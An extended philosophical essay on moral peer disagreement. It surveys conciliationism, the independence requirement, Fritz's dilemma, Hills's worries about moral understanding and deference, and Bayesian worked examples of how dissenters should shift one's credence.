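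The two rules lead to the same conclusion about the restaurant bill. But suppose Zelda disagrees with you about everything. Once you set aside what is in dispute, you have nothing left by which to judge either of you. The first rule would therefore require you to revise all your beliefs, including your belief that grass is green, but the second would not, because you have no reason to think Zelda is as reliable as you are. Vavova, following Christensen, accepts the second rule. She thinks the first turns a problem about disagreement into the older problem of how to answer someone who doubts everything.

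The independence requirement stops you from using your disputed views to dismiss someone, but it also stops you from using them to conclude that she is your peer. The more the two of you disagree about, the less evidence you can use to judge whether she is one.

Vavova uses Elga's names for three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them. Clarisse's disagreement should worry you least, and Ann's should worry you most because you have plenty of independent evidence that she judges well.

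Kieran Setiya argues against conciliationism by imagining people who share all our non-moral beliefs but think we should brutally kill the innocent to please the many. He says we shouldn't become less sure that such killing is wrong, however many of these people there are. Vavova agrees but says we have no reason to regard them as our peers. Cosker-Rowland adds that agreeing with us about ordinary facts is no evidence that they judge moral questions well, just as being good at mental arithmetic is no evidence that someone is good at philosophy.

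This leaves the most basic moral beliefs alone, such as that pain is bad and we should take care of our children. Hardly anyone rejects them, and someone who did would share too little with you to seem like a peer. But Vavova thinks conciliationism probably requires us to be agnostic about harder questions, such as what makes a life good, whether torture or the death penalty is ever justified, whether abortion or euthanasia is permissible (when the people who disagree otherwise share a moral outlook), and which moral theory is correct. The Kantian Christine Korsgaard and the utilitarian Peter Singer should probably regard each other as peers and suspend judgement about their theories, although both can remain confident that it is wrong to kick puppies.

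Vavova doesn't find this result embarrassing. She agrees with Christensen that poor evidence and bias are common on such questions, and adds that a modest person should therefore have been fairly unsure before learning that anyone disagreed. She also expects such cases to be few. Some apparent moral disagreements are really about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. And if 70 out of 100 peers agree with you, you can still be fairly confident.

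Vavova's second rule doesn't establish that you may stay confident when Clarisse disagrees with you, even if conciliationism doesn't require you to revise your belief. Like Christensen, Vavova treats conciliationism as a view about only one kind of evidence, so conciliationists need something else to explain why you may condemn Clarisse. One candidate is Wedgwood's basic trust in your own intuitions, but bigots can appeal to that too.

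### Fritz's dilemma

Elga and Vavova both tell you to set aside what is in dispute, so it matters what counts as part of the dispute. In *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness*, Fritz argues that conciliationists face problems whether they define the dispute narrowly or broadly.

Suppose you and your neighbour have discussed a hundred moral questions. You agree about eighty of them, including lying, theft, cruelty and looking after elderly parents. You disagree about the other twenty, which are all about sex and the family. She thinks that same-sex relationships, divorce and contraception are wrong and that wives should obey their husbands. You are very sure that same-sex relationships are permissible. Should her disagreement make you less sure?

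If the dispute is only about same-sex relationships, you set aside that question and look at her answers to the others. You think she got all nineteen of the other questions about sex and the family wrong, so you have excellent reason to expect her to be wrong about this one, and you can keep your view.

But this lets her dismiss you in the same way. It would also help a segregationist who thinks that schools, buses and marriages should all be separated by race. When you object to segregated schools, he can reply that you are a poor judge of such matters because you are also wrong about buses and marriages. The more such mistakes he makes, the more easily he can ignore his critics. The independence requirement was supposed to stop people from begging the question, but on this reading they can still do it by assuming they are right about related questions.

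You could instead treat all of sexual and family ethics as in dispute and set aside all twenty questions, so that neither of you can use them against the other. But your neighbour agrees with you about all of the other eighty, and as far as you can tell from these, she is as good a judge as you are. So you should treat her as a peer and become much less confident about same-sex relationships, and also about whether wives should obey their husbands. Conciliationism would then undermine beliefs that seem perfectly secure.

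You still have something to judge your neighbour by after setting aside so much. Elga could deny this, and he might be right about Clarisse. Cosker-Rowland makes a similar point against Elga, that people who disagree about abortion still agree that slavery is wrong and that it is wrong to torture innocent people for fun. People can share beliefs like these even when they disagree about basic principles, so Cosker-Rowland thinks that conciliationism affects some fundamental moral beliefs as well.

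A conciliationist might answer that the eighty questions were too easy. Almost everyone thinks cruelty is wrong, so your neighbour's agreement about it is little evidence of how well she judges harder questions. But Cosker-Rowland points out that if you refused to call someone a peer on a question until you knew how she thought about that very question, even a friend with an excellent record of mental arithmetic wouldn't be your peer about tonight's bill. You can still reasonably ask whether the questions someone got right were similar to the one you disagree about, and sexual ethics may be an area in which otherwise sensible people often go wrong.

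But you may be one of those people. If the eighty easy questions don't show that your neighbour judges sexual ethics well, they don't show that you do either. Vavova's second rule wouldn't require you to revise your belief, but only because you had no independent evidence about which of you was more reliable. Something like Sherman's search for bias might provide that evidence. If it doesn't, Fritz's dilemma seems to me the most serious difficulty for the claim that conciliationism leaves our firmest moral convictions untouched.

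Your vegetarian friend agrees with you about almost everything except animals, so she will look like a peer wherever you set the standard for counting as one. The choice of standard therefore makes little difference to your disagreement about meat.

### What the other person counts as evidence

Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, blames the threat of scepticism on an idealised picture of peers. The two diners know what the evidence is because they are looking at the same bill. In ethics, what people count as evidence and how heavily they weigh it depend on their whole outlook, and you may not know someone's outlook well enough to know how they do this. For example, your friend might treat her horror at a slaughterhouse film as evidence that killing pigs is wrong, while you attribute yours to squeamishness.

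Sticker concludes that two things limit who can be a peer. You may not know enough about what someone counts as evidence to consider her a peer. Or you may find that each of you disregards what the other counts as evidence, so neither of you considers the other a peer.

The first limit is plausible for strangers and for anonymous majorities in opinion polls. It is less plausible for close friends, whose disagreement is the most troubling, because you may know a friend's outlook nearly as well as your own. The second limit has the same drawback as defining disputes narrowly. If disregarding your friend's evidence were enough reason not to treat her as a peer, you could dismiss her even when her evidence was good and you were wrong to disregard it.

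### Letting agreement count

These philosophers all try to limit the damage that disagreement does, but Kuespert, in *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023), argues that conciliationism saves us from moral scepticism. We need other people's agreement to justify our confidence in many of our moral beliefs. But how much you trust what someone says should depend on how much you trusted her beforehand, not on whether she agrees with you. So you can treat agreement as support only if you also treat disagreement as a reason for doubt.

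Kuespert argues that agreement and disagreement are symmetrical, since either can bring a new reason or bear on whether you have interpreted your existing reasons correctly. One might object that a person who disagrees always seems to give you a new reason against your belief, while a person who agrees may just be relying on the same reasons as you. Kuespert replies that this compares disagreement that brings a new reason with agreement that doesn't.

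Agreement may also seem to have no effect, since you keep the same belief. Kuespert thinks it seems this way because you usually expect capable people to agree with you. Their agreement is stronger evidence when you expect them to disagree. If your vegetarian friend says she sees nothing wrong with eating mussels, that should reassure you much more than hearing it from a fishmonger.

Kuespert also argues that conciliationists should suspend judgement only for the time being, whereas a sceptic suspends it for good. If more people come to agree, your confidence can return. This offers some hope for questions people are still working out, but it doesn't help much now with abortion, on which Americans are close to evenly split.

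The symmetry also makes it harder to be selective about whom you count as a peer. If Ann counts only people who share her general outlook, as Elga's view encourages, most of them will agree with her about abortion. But she could have predicted that, so by Kuespert's reasoning their agreement should add little to her confidence.

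## Whether heeding disagreement damages moral understanding

Even if your vegetarian friend is your peer, Hills would tell you not to give her bare opinion any weight, because it can't help explain why a moral belief is true. If Hills is right, heeding your friend should leave you understanding less about the ethics of eating meat, or less likely to understand it, than if you had ignored her. Fritz tests this by comparing two people who differ only in whether they heed disagreement.

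### Ephraim and Wanda

Ephraim and Wanda both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about explanatory evidence, which is evidence that could explain why a moral claim is true. Ephraim considers nothing else. Wanda also follows a rule that Fritz calls Minimal Humility. If she learns that the vast majority of people who have spent longer than she has on the explanatory evidence think one of her moral beliefs is false, she should become slightly less confident in it, as long as this doesn't lead her to suspend judgement.

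Suppose it is wrong to eat pork from factory farms because of how much the pigs suffer. Ephraim and Wanda have each worked this out, and each has a credence of 0.9 in it. They then learn that most people who have studied the question for longer disagree. Ephraim stays at 0.9, and Wanda drops to 0.85.

Wanda seems to have lost nothing. She still believes that eating the pork is wrong and that the pigs' suffering makes it wrong. She can explain this to her brother in her own words and work out what it implies about eggs from caged hens. None of Hills's six abilities depends on whether her credence is 0.9 or 0.85. She leaves the bacon on the shelf because of the pigs, just as Ephraim does, so her action has as much moral worth as his. Yet she has let non-explanatory evidence influence a moral belief. Fritz concludes that if something is wrong with revising because of disagreement, it can't be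 that you are responding to evidence of this kind.

Minimal Humility is a very weak rule, but Hills's premise rules out even slight influence from disagreement, so one harmless case is enough to refute the premise. The case doesn't show that larger revisions are also harmless.

Lee and colleagues agree with Fritz and give a more general reason. Becoming less sure of a moral judgement doesn't breach any extra standard that moral judgements have to meet, because you haven't formed a new judgement. They apply this to the view that a moral judgement must come with the right feelings, which are hard to get from someone else's word. If you had the feelings when you formed the judgement, losing some confidence doesn't take them away. Your feelings may also change with your confidence, as when you resent a supposed enemy less because you've become less certain that he wronged you.

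### Giving up the belief for a while

Someone who shares Hills's view could accept Minimal Humility and object only to suspending judgement. On her account, you can't understand why eating pork is wrong unless you judge that it is wrong, so you would lose that understanding if you suspended judgement.

Fritz replies that people often suspend judgement on moral questions for reasons nobody objects to, such as lacking information or needing time to think through a complicated argument. They too give up the possibility of understanding while they are undecided, so this loss can't be what is wrong with suspending judgement because of a disagreement.

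Suspending judgement never produces understanding by itself. Fritz thinks it helps by setting aside a possibly false belief so that you can inquire further. A reliable person's dissent can alert you to a false belief just as a new argument can. This is a reply to anyone who says that ordinary suspension is part of a way of thinking that tends to produce understanding, while suspension because of disagreement isn't.

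Hills gives him some unintended support, since she thinks you usually have to treat a moral question as open before you can answer it for yourself. If reopening a question is a step towards understanding, it is hard to see why your friend's disagreement shouldn't reopen it.

The two kinds of suspension still differ importantly in whether you can end them by thinking further. If you haven't finished thinking through an argument, you can finish it and make up your mind, but when an equally good judge disagrees with you, you may both go back over the arguments and reach the same conclusions as before. You could then remain undecided for years, and if your original belief was true, you would have missed out on understanding it all that time. But you would keep most of what understanding consists of, since you could still explain how the pigs' suffering would make eating pork wrong and what this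 would imply about eggs. You would lack only the judgement that eating pork is wrong, and you could recover that if your confidence returned.

### Understanding and its mere appearance

Whether you should risk this loss depends partly on how likely your belief is to be false. Fritz points out that understanding moral truths can't be the only aim of moral belief. If it were, you could achieve it perfectly by believing every moral claim, true or false, along with an explanation of each, and acquiring the abilities to match. You must also aim to avoid merely apparent understanding, which differs from understanding only in that the belief is false. A defender of segregation, for example, might be able to explain his false view in his own words and apply it to new cases.

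A rule that respects both aims could take one of two forms. On the first, you would keep your belief when a peer disagrees if the belief is true, and abandon it if it is false. Some people could then stand firm, but anyone who was wrong would have to revise because of a bare opinion, which Hills rejects. On the second, the rule would be fallible advice, such as to reconsider or abandon a belief when someone who seems very reliable says it is false. This advice will sometimes lead you away from the truth, but you can follow it without already knowing who is right. Fritz concludes that on either version, someone who sincerely wants moral understanding may have to revise because of disagreement.

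This argument is hard for Hills to resist, because she accepts that understanding requires truth and that you can think you understand when you don't. If you and your friend are equally likely to be right, keeping your belief about meat gives you an even chance of understanding or only seeming to understand. Hills could say that gaining understanding matters far more than avoiding the illusion of it. Someone with those priorities might reasonably stand firm, but they would be gambling, and it is hard to see why every good moral agent should have to do the same.

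Deference often serves both aims poorly. If you believe eating pork is wrong only because your friend says so, and never ask why, you aren't trying to understand a truth or to avoid seeming to understand a falsehood. But Fritz notes an objection from Allan Hazlett, who asks whether someone could defer first and look for the reasons later. If so, even switching beliefs may threaten understanding less than Hills thinks.

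### Howell's argument from virtue

Robert Howell objects to moral deference because he thinks it interferes with becoming virtuous. As Fritz presents the argument, a virtue is a unified set of dispositions to act, feel and believe. Someone who believes she should be generous but isn't disposed to give anything away is not generous. Howell grants that if you can't learn a moral fact for yourself without substantial drawbacks, it may almost always be best to defer, but he thinks something is still wrong with doing so.

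Suppose you stop eating pork only because your friend says it is wrong. If you had to ask, you may already have lacked something a virtuous person has, such as a feeling for animal suffering. Howell puts more weight on what deference does to you afterwards:

- You don't act from a reflective understanding of why eating pork is wrong.
- You are less likely to apply the belief reliably to new cases, such as eggs.
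- The belief is cut off from your other moral beliefs, so you may not notice when it conflicts with them.
- You probably won't acquire the feelings and motives that go with it.

Fritz argues that these worries don't apply to someone who only becomes less sure or suspends judgement. Many people who face disagreement already had a decent moral outlook. If you become less sure of a belief, you can still act on it and apply it to new cases, and if you suspend judgement, you have no belief to apply. Neither response adds a belief that might conflict with the rest of your moral outlook, and weakening a belief is more likely to remove a conflict than to create one.

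Howell's point about feelings and motives is harder to answer. If reflection is the best way to acquire good feelings, perhaps it is also the best way to get rid of bad ones. A man who despises beggars might do better to reason his way out of his contempt than to lose it because other people disapprove. Fritz replies that when you defer, you could usually have found an argument for yourself. But when disagreement makes you 20% less confident, there may be no argument that justifies exactly that change, and it would be odd to look for one. So revising because of disagreement often doesn't take the place of a better way of revising.

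This is convincing about small reductions in confidence, but less so about suspending judgement. Someone who abandons a belief because her peers reject it could perhaps have found the flaw in her argument herself, which might have changed her feelings more. But she can still look for the flaw afterwards, and she now has more reason to. Fritz adds that we ought to abandon a set of attitudes when we get good enough evidence that it is a vice, and he sees no reason why doing so because of disagreement would be worse than doing so because of private reflection.

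### Nguyen on checking your own thinking

Fritz's argument shows that you can heed disagreement without losing understanding. Nguyen helps explain why by distinguishing direct from indirect uses of what someone tells you. You use a friend's opinion directly when you adopt it as your own, and indirectly when you treat the fact that a reliable person disagrees with you as evidence about how well your mind is working. In the homework example, copying your partner's answer is a direct use of it, and comparing it with your own is an indirect one.

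The indirect way involves two processes, moral reasoning and self-checking. Moral reasoning goes from considerations about what is good and bad to a conclusion about what to do. Self-checking uses evidence about your reliability to decide how far to trust that reasoning. Nguyen uses himself as an example. He thinks eating meat is allowed because he thinks animals' lives matter less than human desires, but he hesitates to act on this because not everybody agrees with him. He knows both of these reasons, and the check comes after his moral reasoning without replacing any of it.

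Hills might say that your friend's dissent can prompt you to re-examine your reasons, but has no further importance once you have done so. In his dissertation, *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, Nguyen (2011) calls this view moral self-containment and rejects it. He thinks a thoughtful person's dissent gives you reason to doubt yourself even after you have re-examined the arguments and found hers unconvincing and yours sound, because you used the same abilities both times. If a taste for bacon distorted your reasoning the first time, it may well distort it again.

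Self-checking is not quite free of moral views, although Nguyen insists that it uses only non-moral information. To treat your friend's dissent as a sign that you are mistaken, you must think she is a reliable judge of moral questions, and, as McGrath argued, that is hard to assess without using some moral views of your own. Self-checking is therefore less separate from moral reasoning than comparing homework answers is from doing the sums. But you can hold those moral views for your own reasons, so self-checking can still leave your understanding intact.

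### Replies to Wolff, Hopkins and Nickel

Nguyen uses this distinction to answer several arguments for moral self-sufficiency. In the strictest, Wolff claims that a responsible person makes his own moral laws and never does something just because someone else told him to. On this view, a soldier acts irresponsibly if he follows orders without asking whether they are permissible.

The soldier goes wrong by obeying, which Nguyen distinguishes from accepting guidance. A driver who follows another car to a restaurant in an unfamiliar town accepts guidance. He makes each turn without knowing why, but nobody thinks he has surrendered his autonomy. If the first car runs a red light, he still has to decide whether to run it too, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he was only following. Someone who doubts her view about meat because her friend rejects it is like the driver. She takes in some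 information and decides for herself what to make of it. Nguyen thinks this makes her more autonomous, because she is doing more reasoning.

Lee and colleagues think Fritz dismisses the appeal to autonomy too quickly. They consider it the most promising of the standard objections to moral deference for someone who also wants to rule out revising moral beliefs because of disagreement. Roger Crisp says that someone who accepts moral testimony hands control of their moral sensibility to another person. If so, it would be odd to let people change their confidence on another person's word. But Lee and colleagues also find this argument incomplete. They imagine Poppy, whose only reason for thinking it wrong to eat fish is that fish feel pain. A reliable source tells her that experts now agree they don't. She should give up her view, and nobody would say that she has lost control of her moral thinking.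 Anyone who appeals to autonomy therefore has to explain why revising a moral belief because a friend disagrees would threaten it when Poppy's revision doesn't.

Hopkins requires you to grasp the moral grounds of any moral belief you hold. Nguyen replies that you learn from a friend's dissent that your judgement may be unreliable, which isn't a moral belief. You also understand why her dissent is a reason for doubt.

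Philip Nickel's requirement is more flexible. He thinks we have a general duty to understand our moral beliefs, with occasional exceptions. In his example, a friend who is addicted to heroin asks you for money. You tell him he can have a loan when he gets his life together, and your only justification is that your mother told you to say this. Your friend would be right to find that unsatisfactory. Nickel also argues that understanding helps you act well when circumstances change, because you know which changes matter.

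Nguyen takes this to show that the duty to understand depends on a more basic duty to get things right as often as possible. Flaws in your judgement also make you get things wrong, so the basic duty should require you to look for them. He suggests that you may even have a duty to seek out people who disagree with you. This is a good reply to anyone who values understanding as a way of acting rightly more often. Hills also values it as part of virtue and of acting for the right reasons, so she needn't accept a duty to look for dissenters. But she would still have to explain how listening to them makes understanding harder to achieve.

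### What Hills can answer

Hills could reply that Wanda's belief no longer rests only on moral reasons. Her confidence now depends partly on what other people think, and their opinions are not part of what makes eating pork wrong. In Hills's terms, the structure of Wanda's beliefs no longer mirrors morality.

But losing confidence in a belief doesn't change what it rests on. If you see a thief's face and later learn that the light was poor, you become less sure who it was, but your belief still rests on what you saw. Likewise, Wanda's belief still rests on what happens to the pigs.

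Hills's reply is stronger when people agree with you. As Kuespert argued, if disagreement can lower your confidence, agreement should be able to raise it. Suppose you aren't quite sure enough to believe that eating pork is wrong, and you come to believe it only because three friends agree. Your belief then rests partly on theirs. Minimal Humility avoids this problem because it only lowers confidence, but a full conciliationist can't avoid it. Even so, you may have all the abilities that understanding requires. Another person's judgement, which Hills calls a "rival basis" for belief, needn't weaken the basis you already have.

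Hills also accepts non-explanatory evidence, since she allows virtuous people to defer when their own judgement may be impaired. She therefore needs another reason to exclude disagreement from reliable people.

She could also reply that Fritz and Nguyen are judging uliefs, which aim at exercised moral understanding, by a standard meant for beliefs that aim at knowledge.

This may show that you can ignore your friend without being irrational, but it doesn't show that heeding her would damage your understanding. Wanda exercised her moral understanding when she made her judgement, and she still has it. Hills also says that truth matters as much for uliefs as for beliefs. A ulief that eating meat is permissible fails to achieve its aim if eating meat is wrong, so anyone who forms uliefs should also want to avoid merely apparent understanding.

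Hills could suggest that your friend's dissent should affect only your narrow belief, since she thinks you can have a ulief and a conflicting narrow belief at the same time. You would go on ulieving that eating meat is permissible, while narrowly believing that it is as likely to be wrong as not. But Hills also thinks it is morally important that you act on the ulief, so you would order the steak because of a judgement you thought had only an even chance of being true. This would protect your understanding from disagreement, but it is hard to see why a conscientious person would want to act that way.

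Perhaps moral thinking has some other aim that gives you a reason to ignore certain people. Lee and colleagues imagine Sally and Bertie, who are equally reliable about morality and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats only steak and invests his spare money in factory farming. They think Bertie's opinion should count for less than Sally's, and perhaps for nothing. They tentatively suggest that moral inquiry aims to get people to act rightly together, and that revising your view because of Bertie doesn't help with this, since he will carry on as before. But if Bertie is as reliable as Sally, his dissent is as good a sign as hers that you have made a mistake, and if you eat less meat because of it, some animals may be better off whatever he does.

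### Ordinary moral advice

These arguments mostly grant that something is wrong with moral deference. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) denies this and argues that relying on other people's moral judgement is ordinary and useful. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple want to know whether it would be fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more towards their wedding, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. In another, a journalist going somewhere dangerous wonders whether avoiding her family's questions would be lying. Sliwa thinks that people in such cases may know exactly how everyone will react and still not know what is right, so they are asking for a moral judgement.

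Sliwa gives two reasons for asking someone else about a moral question. You may be biased, as the couple are if they must pay for whatever their parents don't. Or the other person may be better at telling certain cases apart. Someone with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, just as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray. A beginner who asks the doctor about difficult cases may learn to read X-rays herself, and Sliwa thinks people can learn to make moral distinctions in the same way.

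Hills says that taking advice differs from deference because you examine the advice critically and decide whether to accept it. Sliwa replies that sometimes you shouldn't do this. If the couple asked their friend because they didn't trust their own judgement, thinking it over again gives them another chance to talk themselves into the answer they want.

Sliwa also discusses a case that Hills uses against deference. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor makes a mistake, but thinks the mistake is simply believing one person on a question that many thoughtful people disagree about. If Eleanor had asked a different reliable friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. She would make the same mistake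 on a non-moral question if experts disagreed about whether her painting was a real Monet and she simply believed one of them.

This explanation implies that you shouldn't become a vegetarian just because your friend is one. But it doesn't justify confidence that she is wrong, because if one reliable person's verdict can't settle a controversial question, yours can't either. Sliwa similarly argues against McGrath that, without an independent check on moral judgements, you can't establish your own reliability any more than other people's.

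David Enoch describes a case where one person does have evidence that the other is the better judge. Enoch's opinions about military action are easily swayed by emotion, and his colleague's are more careful. As Fritz reports the example, they have often disagreed at first about whether an action was permissible, and Enoch has come to agree with her over time. He therefore has good reason to trust her judgement about war more than his own. The example also suggests that her dissent can help him towards understanding. If he usually comes to agree with her after thinking more, her disagreement today is a sign that he hasn't yet thought enough. But if he came to agree because she wore him down, his change of mind would be much weaker evidence that she was right.

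If moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, as Sliwa holds, heeding disagreement conflicts with it even less. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she objects that Hills's account is too narrow to explain why first-hand experience matters. Spending a week on a pig farm, for example, might improve your moral understanding without making you better at giving explanations. On Sliwa's account, finding out where your judgement goes wrong seems a good way to improve your understanding, and disagreement can help you find out.

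### Testimony that helps you understand

In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that testimony can sometimes give you understanding as well as knowledge. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when what you already think plays a significant part in explaining and justifying what you learn from it. For example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. He orders cuttlefish, and his sister tells him that he shouldn't because cuttlefish are really smart. What she says fits into reasons he already grasps, so he immediately understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish.

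You could object that Sascha worked this out for himself and that his sister's remark merely prompted him. Boyd replies with a similar example. Sarah knows why it is wrong to hit her sister but hasn't thought about her brother, and her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. If Sarah later stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would give up the belief about her brother, and her understanding with it, so her mother's word is part of what justifies the belief. Boyd points out that hardly anyone would have moral understanding if they had to work it out entirely alone, since all of us have relied on our families and peers.

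These examples show that you can trust someone and also understand for yourself. But Sascha's sister gives him a fact about cuttlefish, which Hills would have let him accept anyway, and Sarah's mother draws a comparison that leads Sarah to the reason. Your friend might help you as Sarah's mother does by saying that eating pigs is as bad as eating dogs, if you already understand why eating dogs is wrong. If she says only that eating pork is wrong, she gives you much less to connect with what you already understand, and you will probably have to find the reasons yourself.

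## Lowering confidence while keeping a well-grounded view

Wanda still believed that eating the pork was wrong after her credence fell from 0.9 to 0.85. How much further her credence could have fallen before she stopped believing this depends on how belief is related to credence. On the simplest account, often called the Lockean thesis, you believe something when your credence in it is above a certain threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, Wanda still holds her belief at 0.85.

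Philosophers disagree about where the threshold is. It can't be below 0.5, or you could believe something you thought was probably false, and it can't be 1, or you would believe almost nothing. No number in between is an obvious choice. Some philosophers think the threshold rises when more is at stake. For example, you might believe a sauce has no nuts, then want to check when a guest mentions her allergy.

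Philosophers also disagree about whether a high credence is ever enough for belief. Suppose a fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner. Your credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. If the threshold for belief is 0.99, you believe of every ticket that it will lose, and you also believe that one of them will win. These beliefs can't all be true. Some philosophers accept that reasonable beliefs can be jointly inconsistent, while others conclude that belief takes more than a high credence.

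Dualists think that neither belief nor credence reduces to the other. In *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, Turnbull and Sampson use dualism to explain how you can lower your credence out of respect for a peer while still believing what you did before. They think it would be arrogant to change nothing and servile to give way completely. But dualists need to say when you should give up the belief, because otherwise it could survive any amount of disagreement. The threshold account at least gives an answer, even if the exact threshold is arbitrary.

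On either account, a disagreement can require you to become less confident in a belief without requiring you to give it up. Kappel and Andersen (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that disagreement is evidence that you have made a mistake, and that you should become less confident unless something defeats that evidence. They prefer this rule to splitting the difference or suspending judgement.

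### One dissenter

Suppose your old dog is in severe pain that no vet can cure, and you think it would be permissible to have her put down. You have thought about it carefully, and your credence is 0.99. Your vegetarian friend, who knows everything you know about the dog, thinks it would be wrong. Before you learned her view, you were 90% sure that she was a competent judge of such questions, someone who gets them right 95% of the time. If she isn't, she is only guessing and is right half the time.

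Her dissent is unlikely if you are right and likely if you are wrong:

- If you are right, she disagrees either because she is competent and has made a rare mistake (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045) or because she has guessed wrong (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The total is 0.095.
- If you are wrong, she disagrees either because she is competent and has judged correctly (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) or because she has guessed right (0.05). The total is 0.905.

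You then weight these figures by how likely you thought you were to be right or wrong. The probability that you are right and she disagrees is 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.09405, and the probability that you are wrong and she disagrees is 0.01 × 0.905 = 0.00905. Your new credence is the first figure divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.91. You therefore still believe that it is permissible to have the dog put down if the threshold for belief is 0.9, but not if it is 0.95.

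Your friend's disagreement also lowers your confidence that she is competent, from 0.9 to about 0.52. This is because the probability that she disagrees is 0.1031, and the probability that she disagrees and is competent is 0.0531. You respond to her surprising verdict mostly by doubting her, but your chance of being wrong still rises from 1% to about 9%.

### Ten dissenters

You may be able to keep a belief when one person disagrees, but not when several do. Suppose you again start at 0.99, and this time each person who disagrees with you is right exactly 80% of the time. Each independent dissenter then divides your odds of 99 to 1 by four, by the odds rule used earlier. The first dissenter lowers your credence to about 0.96, the second to 0.86, the third to 0.61 and the fourth to 0.28. After ten, your credence is about one in ten thousand.

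But suppose all ten heard the same lecture and would have repeated whatever the lecturer said. You have then heard one opinion ten times, and your credence should stay at about 0.96. A useful test is whether your friend would still have disagreed with you if the lecturer had taken the opposite view. Many real cases fall in between, as when people grew up in the same church but have since thought about the question for themselves.

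Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, suggests that if 9 million people are on one side of a dispute and 9.7 million on the other, the difference probably isn't relevant. This would be badly wrong if all these people had judged independently and were even slightly better than chance, since a majority of 700,000 would then settle which side was right. The suggestion is sensible only because most people in large populations get their moral views partly from each other.

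### Using your belief against the dissenter

The dog example seems to violate the independence requirement. Your confidence that your friend was competent fell from 0.9 to 0.52 just because she disagreed with you. If your credence about the dog had started at 0.5, her verdict would have left that confidence at 0.9. The whole fall therefore comes from your belief about the dog, which is what the two of you disagree about.

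Whether you can rely on the 0.99 depends on where it came from. If it only expresses how convincing you find your own reasoning, you have to set it aside. If you know that you are right only 90% of the time when you feel this sure about a moral question, you should start from 0.9, and your friend's dissent then lowers your credence to about 0.49 and your confidence in her competence to about 0.72. But if you are right 99% of the time in such cases, you could have worked out before discussing the dog that any disagreement would probably be her mistake. That calculation is the same as in the original example and doesn't depend on which answer you gave.

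But because moral judgements are so hard to check, disagreement may give someone who feels 99% sure much more reason to lower their confidence than the original example suggests.

Still, downgrading a dissenter this way doesn't have to be dogmatic, because it can be reversed. Suppose a second friend, whom you know just as much about, independently agrees with the first. Your credence that it's permissible to have the dog put down then falls from 0.91 to about 0.52, and your confidence that the first friend is competent rises back from 0.52 to about 0.70. If you follow the calculation, you can't keep dismissing one person after another.

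### Why you can dismiss an absurd bill

Almost everyone agrees that you can dismiss the diner who says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. They disagree about whether you rely on your own answer in doing so.

In an early explanation that Fakhri quotes, Christensen says you can see that one person's share must be less than the total, the sort of common-sense check schoolchildren learn, and you have no reason to think your friend made that check. Fakhri replies that we can suppose nobody made it. If your friend really is your peer, it is unclear why you should assume that she was the one who skipped it.

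Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* that disagreement sometimes requires you to revise your belief and sometimes doesn't, depending particularly on how confident you are justified in being and on what you know about your own situation. For example, you might know that you aren't exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, without knowing all of this about your friend. Lackey calls this personal information. On her view, your belief about the $450 bill is so well justified that something must have gone wrong with one of you, and your personal information makes it more likely to be your friend. When the answers are $43 and $45, and you have each done the sum once in your head, you aren't justified in being so confident and have to revise substantially.

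Lackey concludes that we should drop the independence requirement. Christensen uses her idea of personal information to defend the requirement. In his example, you work out your share on paper, check it, and then check it again in several ways with a reliable calculator. You get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she says she got $45.

Christensen thinks you can remain confident that the answer is $43. Two people who were both this careful would hardly ever get different answers, so something strange must have happened. Perhaps one of you is drunk, joking, or only pretending to check. You can rule out most of these explanations in your own case, but you can't be as sure that your friend is sober and sincere. You could have reasoned this way before you saw the bill, without assuming that $43 is right, so the reasoning doesn't beg the question against her.

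The same reasoning doesn't help you much with mental arithmetic. Suppose each of you makes a slip in 5% of sums, and there is a one in a thousand chance that your friend is joking. If you disagree, the chance that her answer is wrong is about 0.051/0.101, or just over half. Now suppose that careful checking reduces the chance of a slip to one in a million. Joking is then by far the most likely explanation, and the chance that her answer is wrong rises to about 99.9%. You know in both cases that you aren't joking, but this makes much difference only in the second, where slips are far rarer than jokes.

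Christensen and Lackey therefore agree about most restaurant bills, but they disagree about what can count as a reason to think your friend is wrong. Lackey includes the strength of your case for the disputed belief, while Christensen allows only the reliability of the method you used. Christensen's answer seems better to me because it explains why high confidence matters without letting people use their conclusions to dismiss their critics.

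The appeal to personal information also has unwelcome consequences for anyone hoping to protect a moral belief. Christensen notes that people hardly ever disagree about sums like 2 + 2 = 4, unlike controversial questions. If your friend told you it was fine to torture a dog for fun, you could reasonably suspect that she was joking. But if she says it would be wrong to have your dying dog put down, she is probably sober and means it. Your personal information doesn't rule out the likelier sources of moral error, such as a selfish motive or a narrow upbringing, because you may have these without noticing. You also learn more about her state of mind as you talk to her, so any advantage you had from knowing only your own should shrink.

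In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong argues that Lackey's view permits dogmatism even in ordinary factual disputes. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and is sure it is his student Tom Grabit. He calls out Tom's name, and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who also teaches Tom, says that Tom told him he would be thousands of miles away and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith has excellent grounds for his belief, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. If those two facts always justify standing firm, Keith needn't become any less confident, which seems plainly wrong.

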